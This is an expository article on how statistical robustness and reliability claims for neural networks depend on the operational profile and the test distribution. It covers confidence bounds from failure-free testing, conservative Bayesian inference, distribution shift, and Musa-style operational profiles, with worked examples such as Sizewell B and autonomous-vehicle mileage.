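# Operational profiles and test-distribution assumptions behind statistical robustness claims

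## What a statistical robustness claim says and what it assumes

A statistical robustness claim is a statement, based on a sample of tests, about how often a neural network fails. A typical claim is that the network fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, with 95% confidence. Assessors rely on samples because nobody can try every input and because a single failed test decides very little. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, assumes that testers can always find some picture that a network gets wrong, and that one error in 10,000 cases may still be acceptable. The failure rate is therefore what matters, but it depends on the population of inputs, so the claim covers only inputs that arise in the same way, and in the same proportions, as the test inputs.

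### The parts of a claim

The claim above has four parts but states only two of them. The 0.1% is the bound, an upper limit on how often the network fails. The 95% is the confidence level, which describes the assessor's procedure rather than the network. Over many uses, such a procedure sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. The numbers are meaningless without the other two parts, the definition of failure and the distribution of the inputs, which the claim leaves out.

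Identifying failures requires an oracle to decide whether each output is correct, such as a human label, a written rule or a panel of experts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the oracle's judgement, since an oracle can miss failures and reject acceptable outputs. The assessor must also choose which errors count. In an example from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), labelling a red traffic light green is a safety problem, while the opposite mistake only hurts performance. A bound on all errors is therefore a different claim about the network from a bound on dangerous errors.

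The words "of inputs" leave the distribution unstated, that is, which inputs occur and how often each kind does. Zhao gives a complete example for a customer-support system built on a language model. For customers whose requests follow a stated profile, a company accepts a given version of the service for one billing-dispute conversation only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%. The example also specifies the unit (one conversation, not one reply or one hour of service) and the version of the system, which shorter claims tend to leave out.

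### An average over a named distribution

Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the next input is $x$, $f(x)$ for the network's output, and $O(x, f(x))$ for the oracle's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,O(x, f(x)).$$

The failure probability $p$ is the sum of the probabilities that $P$ assigns to the inputs on which the network fails, or an integral if the inputs are continuous. Engineers who build protection systems, such as those that shut down a plant, call $p$ the probability of failure on demand. When $P$ describes real use, it is called the operational profile, a concept that Zhao and colleagues take from the software engineer John Musa.

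Because frequencies act as weights, the number of faults in a system is a poor guide to $p$. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the reduction from removing one fault that surfaces every five years.

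A system can also meet an average failure rate while failing some groups far more often than others. Wiesbrock imagines a system that must detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million, and the two groups are equally common. The overall rate is then about the permitted level, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. A guarantee for each group requires a separate claim over that group's own distribution.

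### Two honest testers, two results

Wiesbrock's main example is a network that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker promises a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. The customer hires two testers, who each pick 1,000 pictures but with different proportions of cats and dogs.

| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Correct | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
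| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% | 6% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% | 14% |
| German mix | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The last row uses a ratio of about three dogs to four cats, Wiesbrock's figure for Germany. The maker has comfortably kept the promise according to Tester 1's results but broken it according to Tester 2's, although both testers measured correctly and the network is the same throughout. If $d$ is the share of dogs, the expected accuracy is $95 - 10d$ per cent, so the promise holds exactly when dogs make up no more than half of the pictures.

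Weighting each tester's results for cats and for dogs by the German ratio would make the two figures agree, at 90.7%. If each tester instead used a million pictures in the same proportions as before, both would be far more certain of their figures, but the figures would be just as far apart.

That repair assumes that the 85% holds for the dogs that German users photograph, not just for the dogs in the test. If long-snouted dogs are harder to recognise and one tester has too few of them, correcting the ratio of dogs to cats does not remove the resulting error. Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the pictures further until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. He concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, and settles for as fine a division as the tester can manage.

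### Which inputs occur, and what disturbs them

Robustness involves a second distribution, over small changes to an input. A robustness test usually starts from an ordinary input, such as a picture of a cat, and changes it slightly with noise, blur or a shift in brightness. Local robustness means that the output stays correct for all, or most, small changes to that one input. The output has to be correct and not just stable because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is useless even though it is perfectly stable under any disturbance.

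Most research on robustness examines the worst case, which is whether any change within a set size produces an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the statistical question of how probable an error is when the changes are drawn at random from a specified distribution. This question can't be answered until the distribution is specified, so *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, includes the distribution in the definition.

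A complete claim therefore rests on two layers. Let $d$ be a demand, meaning one thing that a user asks of the system, such as classifying a particular scene. Let $K(x \mid d)$ be the probability that the demand arrives as the concrete input $x$. Then

$$p = \sum_d P(d) \sum_x K(x \mid d)\,O(x, f(x)).$$

A wrong $K$ can make the estimated failure probability wrong even when $P$ is right. Suppose a network fails on 1% of pictures with sensor noise and 10% of pictures with motion blur. A test with nine noisy pictures for every blurred one gives a failure probability of 1.9%. If the cameras in use produce noise and blur equally often, the true failure probability is 5.5%, even though the test's mix of cats and dogs matched the mix in use.

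*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a fixed and known distribution of disturbances, $K$, "an unrealistic expectation in practice". Its method instead learns a distribution from data, chosen to give a cautious estimate of robustness. On three standard image datasets, networks were less robust under the learned distributions than under those researchers commonly assume. The choice of distribution therefore affects the result, but the experiments do not show which disturbances a given camera will produce.

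Zhao warns against the opposite error, which is to count variation such as blur again as a separate risk when the assessor's cat photographs were sampled from real use and so already include it.

### Limits and frequencies

People who build automated vehicles describe intended use through an operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, follows the motor industry in defining an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, including restrictions on surroundings, place and time of day. An ODD sets the boundary of these conditions but usually doesn't specify how often each one occurs. An operational profile adds those frequencies.

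Automated valet parking shows the difference. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the parking function to work within the limits of its ODD and never to drive faster than 30 km/h. As an example with invented numbers, two car parks could satisfy the same ODD, with the same ramps, lighting and speed limit, but one serves an office and the other a supermarket. A pedestrian crosses the car's path on 5% of trips at the office and 60% at the supermarket. If the system fails once in 1,000 trips with a pedestrian and once in 100,000 without, its failure probability is about 6 in 100,000 trips at the office and about 60 in 100,000 at the supermarket, a tenfold increase without any car leaving the ODD.

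Assessors commonly specify a profile by dividing the possible inputs into non-overlapping demand classes and giving each class a probability. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) takes these probabilities from a log of past use or a declaration by the team that runs the system. Here the two demand classes are trips with a pedestrian and trips without.

The distinction between an ODD and an operational profile is not sharp. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by parameters, their permitted ranges and, "when relevant", distributions of occurrences over time. Its worked example, a machine-learned component for take-off, includes only ranges, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. An airline that flies from coastal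 airports and one that flies from mountain airports could both stay within those ranges and have hardly any typical take-offs in common. To interpret a failure probability, we therefore need to know how often different conditions occurred in the tests, as well as that the tests stayed within the ODD.

### Three kinds of shift

The distribution shift that matters for a bound is a difference between the test distribution, which the assessor drew the test inputs from, and the deployment distribution, which the system's real inputs come from. Researchers sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the right answer for it.

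In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the right answer for any given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for a pedestrian in one is still "pedestrian".

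Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes a medical case in which prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who catch it show the same clinical picture as before. The two testers of the cats-and-dogs network also differed by a label shift, so correcting the ratio of dogs to cats was enough to reconcile their results.

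Concept shift is a change in the correct output for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, and can happen even when the inputs are as frequent as before. Hodge and colleagues describe a label whose definition changes as knowledge grows. For example, if a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, some readings that were previously normal now count as hypertension, and a network that still classifies them as normal is wrong.

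Papers use the names for types of distribution shift differently, so it is safer to go by the formulas. For example, Hodge and colleagues give the appearance of a new class as an example of label shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats it as concept shift.

Each kind of shift affects the formula for $p$ differently. Covariate shift changes the weights $P(x)$ but not the verdicts $O(x, f(x))$, so an assessor who knows the new weights can in principle reuse old test results. Under label shift, the failure rate within each class stays the same, and only the mix of classes needs correcting. Concept shift changes the verdicts, so the assessor must judge the old outputs again, because reweighting the old verdicts will not give the right answer. Old results also cannot be reused for deployment inputs outside the support of the test distribution, which is the set of inputs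 it can produce. If the test had no night images, for example, there are no results for night images to reweight.

### Why the training data are beside the point

Most writing on machine learning measures distribution shift from the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it as a change between training and deployment, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a difference between the training and test distributions. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural-network robustness (2025) also measures it from the training data. This makes sense for someone trying to build a better network, because networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data.

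A bound on the failure probability has a different dependence. Once training is over, $f$ is a fixed function, and the training distribution appears nowhere in the formula for $p$. Training affects how large $p$ is. Whether the test measured the right $p$ depends on the match between test and deployment. (The assessor does have to keep the test inputs out of the training data, or the network may simply have memorised them.)

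One gap can be wide when the other is absent. Suppose a developer trains the cats-and-dogs network mostly on cats and then sells it to an animal shelter where nine animals in ten are dogs. The gap between training and deployment is wide, and the network may well perform badly. But if the assessor tests it on a random sample of the shelter's photographs, the bound is still sound, and it will show a high failure rate if the network has one.

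Now suppose that the developer collects equal numbers of cats and dogs, trains on most of the pictures and tests on the rest. The training and test distributions match, so there is no shift by the definition in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. With the recognition rates from Wiesbrock's example, accuracy is 90% on the test but 86% at the shelter. This situation is more common, or at least standard practice tends to produce it. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally balance their training data because they want good results in every category and often do not yet know the profile. They add that the usual accuracy test assumes that the test set represents the profile. But a test set split off from a balanced collection represents the balance that the developer chose instead.

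## How test results become a bound on the failure probability

Even when an assessor has drawn the test inputs from the right distribution and has a good oracle, the tests produce only a count, such as no failures in 3,000 runs. A short calculation turns that count into a bound on the failure probability. Engineers were using this calculation on nuclear protection systems decades ago.

### Tests without a failure

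Let $q$ be the failure probability and $N$ the number of tests. If the tests are independent, each one passes with probability $1-q$, and all of them pass with probability $(1-q)^N$. A large $q$ makes a clean run unlikely. An assessor who sees a clean run can therefore reject every $q$ that gave it a chance of less than $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 5% for a claim at 95% confidence. The bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance is exactly $\alpha$:

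$$(1-q)^N = \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 1-\alpha^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, build the bound this way, following Clopper and Pearson. The approximation is conservative because it always lies slightly above the exact value.

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is very close to 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Claiming a failure probability of at most 0.001 requires 2,995 tests without a failure. At 99% confidence the numerator rises to 4.6, and the formula above gives 4,603 tests for the same claim. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602. This matches a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure probability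 as equally likely, which needs one test fewer.

Systems that meet the requirement often fail at least once during testing. A network with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

### Allowing for some failures

Since neural networks nearly always fail on something, assessors usually need a bound that tolerates failures. Clopper and Pearson's method extends to this case. With $k$ failures in $N$ tests, the upper bound is the value of $q$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures has dropped to $\alpha$:

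$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}q^i(1-q)^{N-i}=\alpha.$$

Setting $k=0$ gives the earlier formula. (The full Clopper-Pearson interval also has a lower limit, which isn't needed for an "at most" claim.) The table shows roughly how many tests it takes to support a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.001.

| Failures seen | Tests needed at 95% | Tests needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
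| 1 | 4,740 | 6,640 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 8,400 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 10,040 |

The assessor has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose the assessor aims for a run with no failures, sees one, and continues to 4,742 tests to try to qualify under the second row. Under this procedure, a network with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%, because it gets two attempts. Further extensions would raise the chance again.

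Planning a test also means deciding how often a good network should pass. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula from power analysis. Let $p_0$ be the permitted failure probability and $p$ the lower value that the developer believes the network achieves. Then

$$n \ge \left(\frac{\sigma\,z_{1-\alpha}+\sigma_0\,z_{1-\beta}}{p_0-p}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sigma_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ are the standard deviations of a single pass-or-fail result at the two rates, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $1-\alpha$. For $p_0=0.001$, $p=0.0005$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.10$, the formula gives about 23,900 tests, eight times as many as the clean run requires.

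Wiesbrock's $\alpha$ is the risk of rejecting a network whose failure probability is only 0.0005, and his $\beta$ is the risk of accepting one whose failure probability is 0.001. The plan above therefore gives 90% confidence in the 0.001 limit. An assessor who wants 95% has to swap the two risks, which raises the required sample size to about 26,000. In a test of that size, a network with a failure probability of 0.0005 would fail 13 times on average, and the assessor could accept a network with up to 17 failures.

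### The conditions behind the bound

IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. As Bishop and Povyakalo report, it attaches five conditions to the failure-free bound for systems that rarely face a demand:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
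3. An adequate mechanism detects any failures that occur.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No failure occurs.

A reactor protection system nearly meets them all. It monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down when a reading leaves the safe range. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so the software starts every demand in the same state. The oracle is simple too, since every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. The distribution is harder to get right, because the number of tests for each kind of incident should be proportional to how often that incident happens, and some incidents are very rare. If the proportions are wrong, the bound applies to a plant with a different mix of incidents. Bishop and Povyakalo's paper is mainly about the larger bound that applies in that case.

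Independent tests are much harder to get with a camera. If 3,000 video frames come from only 30 scenes, and the network gets either every frame of a scene right or every frame wrong, the assessor has only 30 independent tests. If all 30 pass, the 95% bound on the failure probability is 9.5%, almost a hundred times the 0.1% that counting frames would give.

An oracle that misses failures also makes the bound too low. If it misses half of all failures at random, the tests bound only the failures it catches, and the correct bound for all failures is twice as high. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as an object that the system and the human labellers mislabel in the same way, no number of tests can bound the probability of that kind.

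The exact formula holds for any $N$, and even with ten tests the approximation is only 16% too high. But with fewer than 100 tests, the bounds are too weak to be useful, since even 100 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure probability.

If the system fails a test, the failure-free formula no longer applies, but the assessor can use the Clopper-Pearson bound instead as long as the system stays the same. If the system is repaired, the earlier passes no longer count. Bishop and Povyakalo note that engineers correct nuclear protection software after a failure and test it again from scratch. A retrained network also has to be tested again, because the old results came from a different function.

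### Sizewell B

The best-known example of this kind of testing is that of the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on it to support a claimed failure probability of $10^{-3}$. By the formula above, 5,000 demands without a failure give 99.3% confidence in that claim.

The original requirement was $10^{-4}$. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported it with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that $10^{-3}$ was enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the revised figure on the strength of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. The statistical tests were run only after the reactor was licensed, so they supported a decision the regulators had already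 made. There were also too few tests to support the original target, since 5,000 demands without a failure give only 39% confidence in $10^{-4}$, and 99% confidence would have required about 46,000.

Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody had established how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed them to be. They add that IEC 61508 includes nothing about the confidence behind its own reliability levels.

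### Conservative Bayesian inference

The confidence in the failure-free bound means that a system worse than the bound would pass every test at most 5% of the time. A regulator would usually prefer to know the probability that this system is good, given that it passed. Calculating that probability requires Bayes' theorem and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before any testing. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

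Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, requires an assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend. It then uses the worst prior that fits those beliefs. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below $10^{-5}$ and will commit to nothing else. The worst prior puts the other 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, a thousand times the expert's figure. Bishop and colleagues concede that this conservatism can be "very unforgiving" until failure-free tests supplement the belief.

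Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out what happens once tests arrive. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, the developers' engineering goal, and let $b$ be the looser bound that the assessor wants to claim. After $n$ clean tests, the lowest confidence in $b$ consistent with that belief is

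$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The worst prior allows only two possibilities. The system may just meet the goal, in which case a clean run is as unlikely as it can be for a system that meets the goal. Or it may just miss the required bound, in which case a clean run is as likely as it can be for a system that misses the bound.

With $b=10^{-3}$, $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and a required confidence of 95%, an assessor who starts out 90% sure of the goal needs about 830 clean tests, whereas the classical formula requires 2,995. One who is 50% sure needs about 3,270, and one who is 10% sure needs about 5,710. The savings come entirely from the prior belief, and at $\theta=95\%$ the method requires no tests. So the argument for $\theta$ deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test results. One safeguard is that no amount of testing can support a bound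 below $\varepsilon$.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different purpose. The prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate, so using one in place of the other gives an overly optimistic result.

### Doubts about independence

The same approach can be used when an assessor isn't sure that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model with two unknowns, the failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. If $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures come in clusters and so do successes. If $\lambda=1$, every test repeats the result of the one before, so a system passes all its tests with probability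 $1-x$, however many there are. For example, a system with a failure probability slightly above $10^{-4}$ would pass a million tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

The assessor states how strongly they believe in positive and in negative correlation, and the calculation again finds the worst prior. Salako and Zhao gave three imaginary assessors a 5% belief in each. As clean tests accumulated, confidence in a bound of $10^{-4}$ rose at first, much as it would under independence. It then peaked and fell towards zero, because a very long clean run is unlikely even for a good system with some small chance of failing, unless the tests are perfectly correlated. The belief in positive correlation affected this result, but varying the belief in negative correlation made no visible difference.

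Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound. In Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a system with an engineering goal of $10^{-5}$ passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the 99% bound on its failure probability is $4.7\times10^{-5}$. A prior belief of just 0.35% in positive correlation raises the bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. A system that only just meets the goal would pass that many independent tests about 37% of the time, while a bad system would pass nearly every time if the tests were perfectly correlated. Passing the tests therefore increases the weight of the 0.35% doubt almost threefold relative to the hypothesis of a good system, to roughly the 1% chance of error that a 99% claim allows.

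Confidence does not collapse in this way if the software might contain no faults at all, which Salako and Zhao consider plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for automated vehicles, which rely on machine learning. For the vehicles, a few failures can help, because perfectly correlated tests would either all pass or all fail. An early failure among passes therefore rules out perfect correlation, and confidence can then climb towards certainty, though only after a great many more successes.

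Modelling the dependence between test results does not correct a wrong operational profile. In Salako and Zhao's model, $x$ is the failure probability on demands from the operational profile, and they require testers to generate each test case with the probability that it has in real use. The parameter $\lambda$ describes only how one result depends on the last, so an assessor cannot use it to discover that dogs are missing from the sample. Tester 1 in the cats-and-dogs example could pick every picture independently and still settle on the wrong failure rate. Salako and Zhao mention that a bad system might pass every test because the tests are unrepresentatively easy or the test generator is faulty, so a belief in positive correlation can partly account for these possibilities. But that belief only lowers the assessor's confidence, and identifying the missing inputs requires evidence about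 how people use the system.

### What a lower target costs

The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests. Bishop and colleagues mention a civil aviation requirement of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for some flight-critical electronics. Showing that at 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft.

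A widely cited study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applies this reasoning to automated cars. It treats each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of a fatal accident. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives the study's figure of 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

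Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, replied that the calculation ignores what engineers know before the cars reach the road. For example, a car might have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Suppose this makes the assessor 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference then requires only 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is just 10% confident, it requires 476 million. The two approaches require the same mileage at a prior confidence of about 49%, so the Bayesian approach reduces the mileage only for someone who already thinks the car is probably a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a lot to believe before road testing.

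Deaths during testing change the comparison. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the RAND method needs about 5 billion miles, over which Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths. With that many deaths and the same 90% prior confidence, their method needs 79 billion miles. Much of the increase comes from the assumption that no car can have a fatality rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile. The worst prior puts the good cars at exactly that rate, which makes 43 deaths almost impossible, so it takes many more miles to outweigh the evidence from those deaths. With a floor of $10^{-12}$, the same formula gives about 45 billion miles.

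All of these mileages also assume that the car keeps driving under the conditions of the test. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support its claim there, and now wants to move to another. The miles from the first city count in full only if the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in the second. That certainty cannot come from those miles, because they contain no information about the new city's roads, weather or traffic. At 99% certainty, the company needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city, and at 80% about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the old city.

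## Writing down expected use as a probability distribution

The bounds in the previous section all assume that test demands occur with the same probabilities as in real use, so someone has to write those probabilities down. Musa and his colleagues developed the operational profile in the 1980s for this purpose. Musa (1996) recalls in *The Operational Profile* that they wanted realistic tests and reliability figures that reflected that realism. Their method suits software that performs a short list of tasks, but a camera on a train can encounter any combination of weather, track, signals and traffic, and describing these conditions takes a more elaborate method.

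### From customers to operations

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a five-step procedure in which each step is more detailed than the last. The engineer first lists the kinds of customer who will buy the system and estimates each kind's share of total use. The second step is to divide each kind of customer into kinds of user. The third is to list the system modes, such as normal running and maintenance, and the fourth is to list the functions that users need in each mode. Finally, the engineer maps these functions onto operations, the tasks that the finished software carries out, and gives each operation a probability.

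Musa's running example is Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T telephone service. Subscribers enter the numbers where they can be reached, and the system forwards their voice and fax calls. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, Musa names three of the operations: entering a phone number, processing a fax call and auditing part of the number database. Fax calls make up 17% of use. On a slide, Musa (1999) assigns a probability of 0.18 to voice calls answered by a subscriber without a pager.

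The earlier steps help the engineer estimate such figures. Suppose that businesses account for 60% of use and private subscribers for 40%, and that faxes make up 25% of business use and 5% of private use. The overall share of faxes is then $0.6\times0.25+0.4\times0.05=0.17$. If the company later sells mostly to private subscribers, the engineer can recalculate the share without starting again.

Testers prepare test cases in proportion to the profile, so 85 of Fone Follower's 500 test cases went to fax calls. Within an operation, however, Musa has testers choose with equal probability among classes of input that the software processes differently, such as forwarding to a number in the local calling area. This assumes that each class is equally common in real use, which is usually wrong. Suppose faxes can go to local, long-distance or foreign numbers, and the software fails on 3% of foreign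 faxes and on no others. The test would give a failure probability of 1% for fax calls. If only 2% of real faxes go abroad, the true figure is 0.06%. If the fault affects local faxes instead, and 90% of real faxes are local, the test still gives 1% but the true figure is 2.7%.

### Structure and frequencies

Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* usefully separates the usage model, which lists what users can do, from the usage profile, which gives how often they do it. The usage model is a hierarchical Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A simulated run selects a type of user, then a user of that type, then a service. The probabilities can depend on what each user is already doing, so that somebody halfway through a sequence is more likely to continue it than a new user is to start it.

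When users' habits change, the engineer can keep the model and replace only the profile. Wohlin uses the example of an invented telecommunications system with four services, which testing has certified for a mean time between failures of 50 time units. He estimates that eight faults remain and simulates a new pattern of use. The first six failures occur at intervals of 30 units or less, so the system no longer meets its requirement, although the software is unchanged. His calculation requires an estimate of how many faults each service contains and how easily each fault causes a failure. Neural networks have no comparable list of faults, so only the separation of model from profile applies to them.

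### Where the probabilities come from

Musa thinks engineers worry too much about finding the numbers. He says in the StickyMinds article that the business side of a company often has usage data that its engineers don't know about. A previous release or a similar system may supply the rest. Even a new product usually has a business case, which must estimate how much customers will use each function. (Business cases are written to win approval, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion.) If none of these sources has the data, Musa recommends making a reasonable estimate, because he thinks a profile with errors is far better than none.

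Strigini and Littlewood (1997) are more cautious in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, which they wrote for suppliers to the European Space Agency. They report Musa's estimate that a profile takes between a person-week and a person-year of work, and about two person-months for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. Engineers who know a physical plant can often judge how frequently its control software will perform each function. Judgements about software that people use directly are often wrong, because users use new functions in ways nobody foresaw. Adding a function can also change how often people use the old ones.

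The engineer must also decide what counts as one input. For a reactor protection system, it can be a single demand. A flight control system reads its sensors repeatedly, and each reading depends strongly on the one before. Strigini and Littlewood therefore recommend treating a whole trajectory, such as a manoeuvre or a mission, as one input. The profile must then assign probabilities to trajectories.

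Nobody can list every input with its probability, but engineers have three practical substitutes. They can describe a quantity by a mathematical function, such as a normal distribution for the weights of parts on an assembly line. They can divide demands into classes, as in the car-park example. They can also specify a process that generates inputs in the right proportions, such as running a simulator or replaying recorded use. Engineers can combine these methods, for instance by listing a system's modes and replaying recorded demands within each mode.

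Whatever the method, the profile must include the probabilities of combinations of attributes. Strigini and Littlewood imagine software that processes hospital patients, of whom 45% are male and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that treats sex and pregnancy as independent will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men.

Possible combinations in the wrong proportions are harder to notice than impossible ones and can distort a failure estimate just as much. Suppose heavy rain occurs in 10% of scenes and dusk in 10%, and a network fails on 5% of scenes with both and on no others. The frequencies of heavy rain and dusk alone don't determine the failure probability. If the two are independent, they coincide in 1% of scenes and the failure probability is 0.05%. If heavy rain occurs only at dusk, they coincide in 10% of scenes and the failure probability is 0.5%.

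### One profile or several

A system that different people use in different places has more than one profile. Strigini and Littlewood discuss a control system installed in several plants, each with its own equipment and procedures. The assessor can average the plants' profiles and test once, or test separately under each profile, which costs more. The average is enough to predict the yearly loss across all the plants if each failure costs the owner a known amount. But it doesn't help when each plant is dangerous and needs its own licence, because the regulator has to know how the system will perform in that plant. The average profile may also not match any real user's. A word processor tested under it may be much less reliable for a lawyer who relies on footnotes.

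Separate profiles are also convenient for a system with distinct modes of operation, such as a spacecraft that goes through launch, orbit, re-entry and landing. If $m$ stands for a mode, the probability of an input $x$ is

$$P(x)=\sum_m P(x\mid m)\,P(m).$$

As with the ratio of dogs to cats, an assessor who has tested each mode separately can correct the result for a new $P(m)$, such as for a mission with a longer orbit. Even if the new $P(m)$ is unknown, the overall failure probability must lie between those of the best and worst modes. Both conclusions depend on $P(x\mid m)$ staying the same, so they would not hold for a new type of landing site, for example.

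### Errors in the profile

Strigini and Littlewood distinguish three reasons why the test inputs may not match real use. The engineer may be wrong about the profile, may simplify it in order to write it down, or may draw a sample that happens to be unrepresentative. In their example, control software behaves differently within a narrow range of critical temperatures, which occurs 1% of the time. A random sample of 100 tests has a 37% chance of including no critical temperature. The confidence level accounts for this sampling error, but not for the error of an engineer who believes that critical temperatures occur 1% of the time when they really occur 5% of the time.

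In principle, such a mistake can make the estimated failure probability wrong by any amount. If a system fails on every input of one kind and on no input of another, the estimate depends entirely on the mix. Musa (1994) examined how much realistic mistakes matter in a conference paper, *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*. Three years later, Strigini and Littlewood noted claims that the errors likely in practice usually have small effects, but judged that there was still too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations were safe.

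How much an error in the profile matters also depends on how low the target failure probability is. Suppose a profile omits a kind of demand that makes up one in 100,000 demands in real use, and the software always fails on it. The omission adds $10^{-5}$ to the failure probability, which is a negligible 1% of a target of $10^{-3}$ but ten times a target of $10^{-6}$. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that even if testers could run enough tests to support a very strong claim, they would not be equally confident that the tests were realistic.

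Wohlin expects errors in the profile to make software look more reliable than it is. Testers who follow a wrong profile find and fix faults in the operations they believe to be common, and leave faults in the operations that people actually use. This argument depends on testers making repairs. If a network stays fixed during testing, a wrong profile can make it look either more or less reliable than it is. In the cats-and-dogs example, the tester who used too many dogs overestimated the failure rate.

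### From an ODD to a distribution

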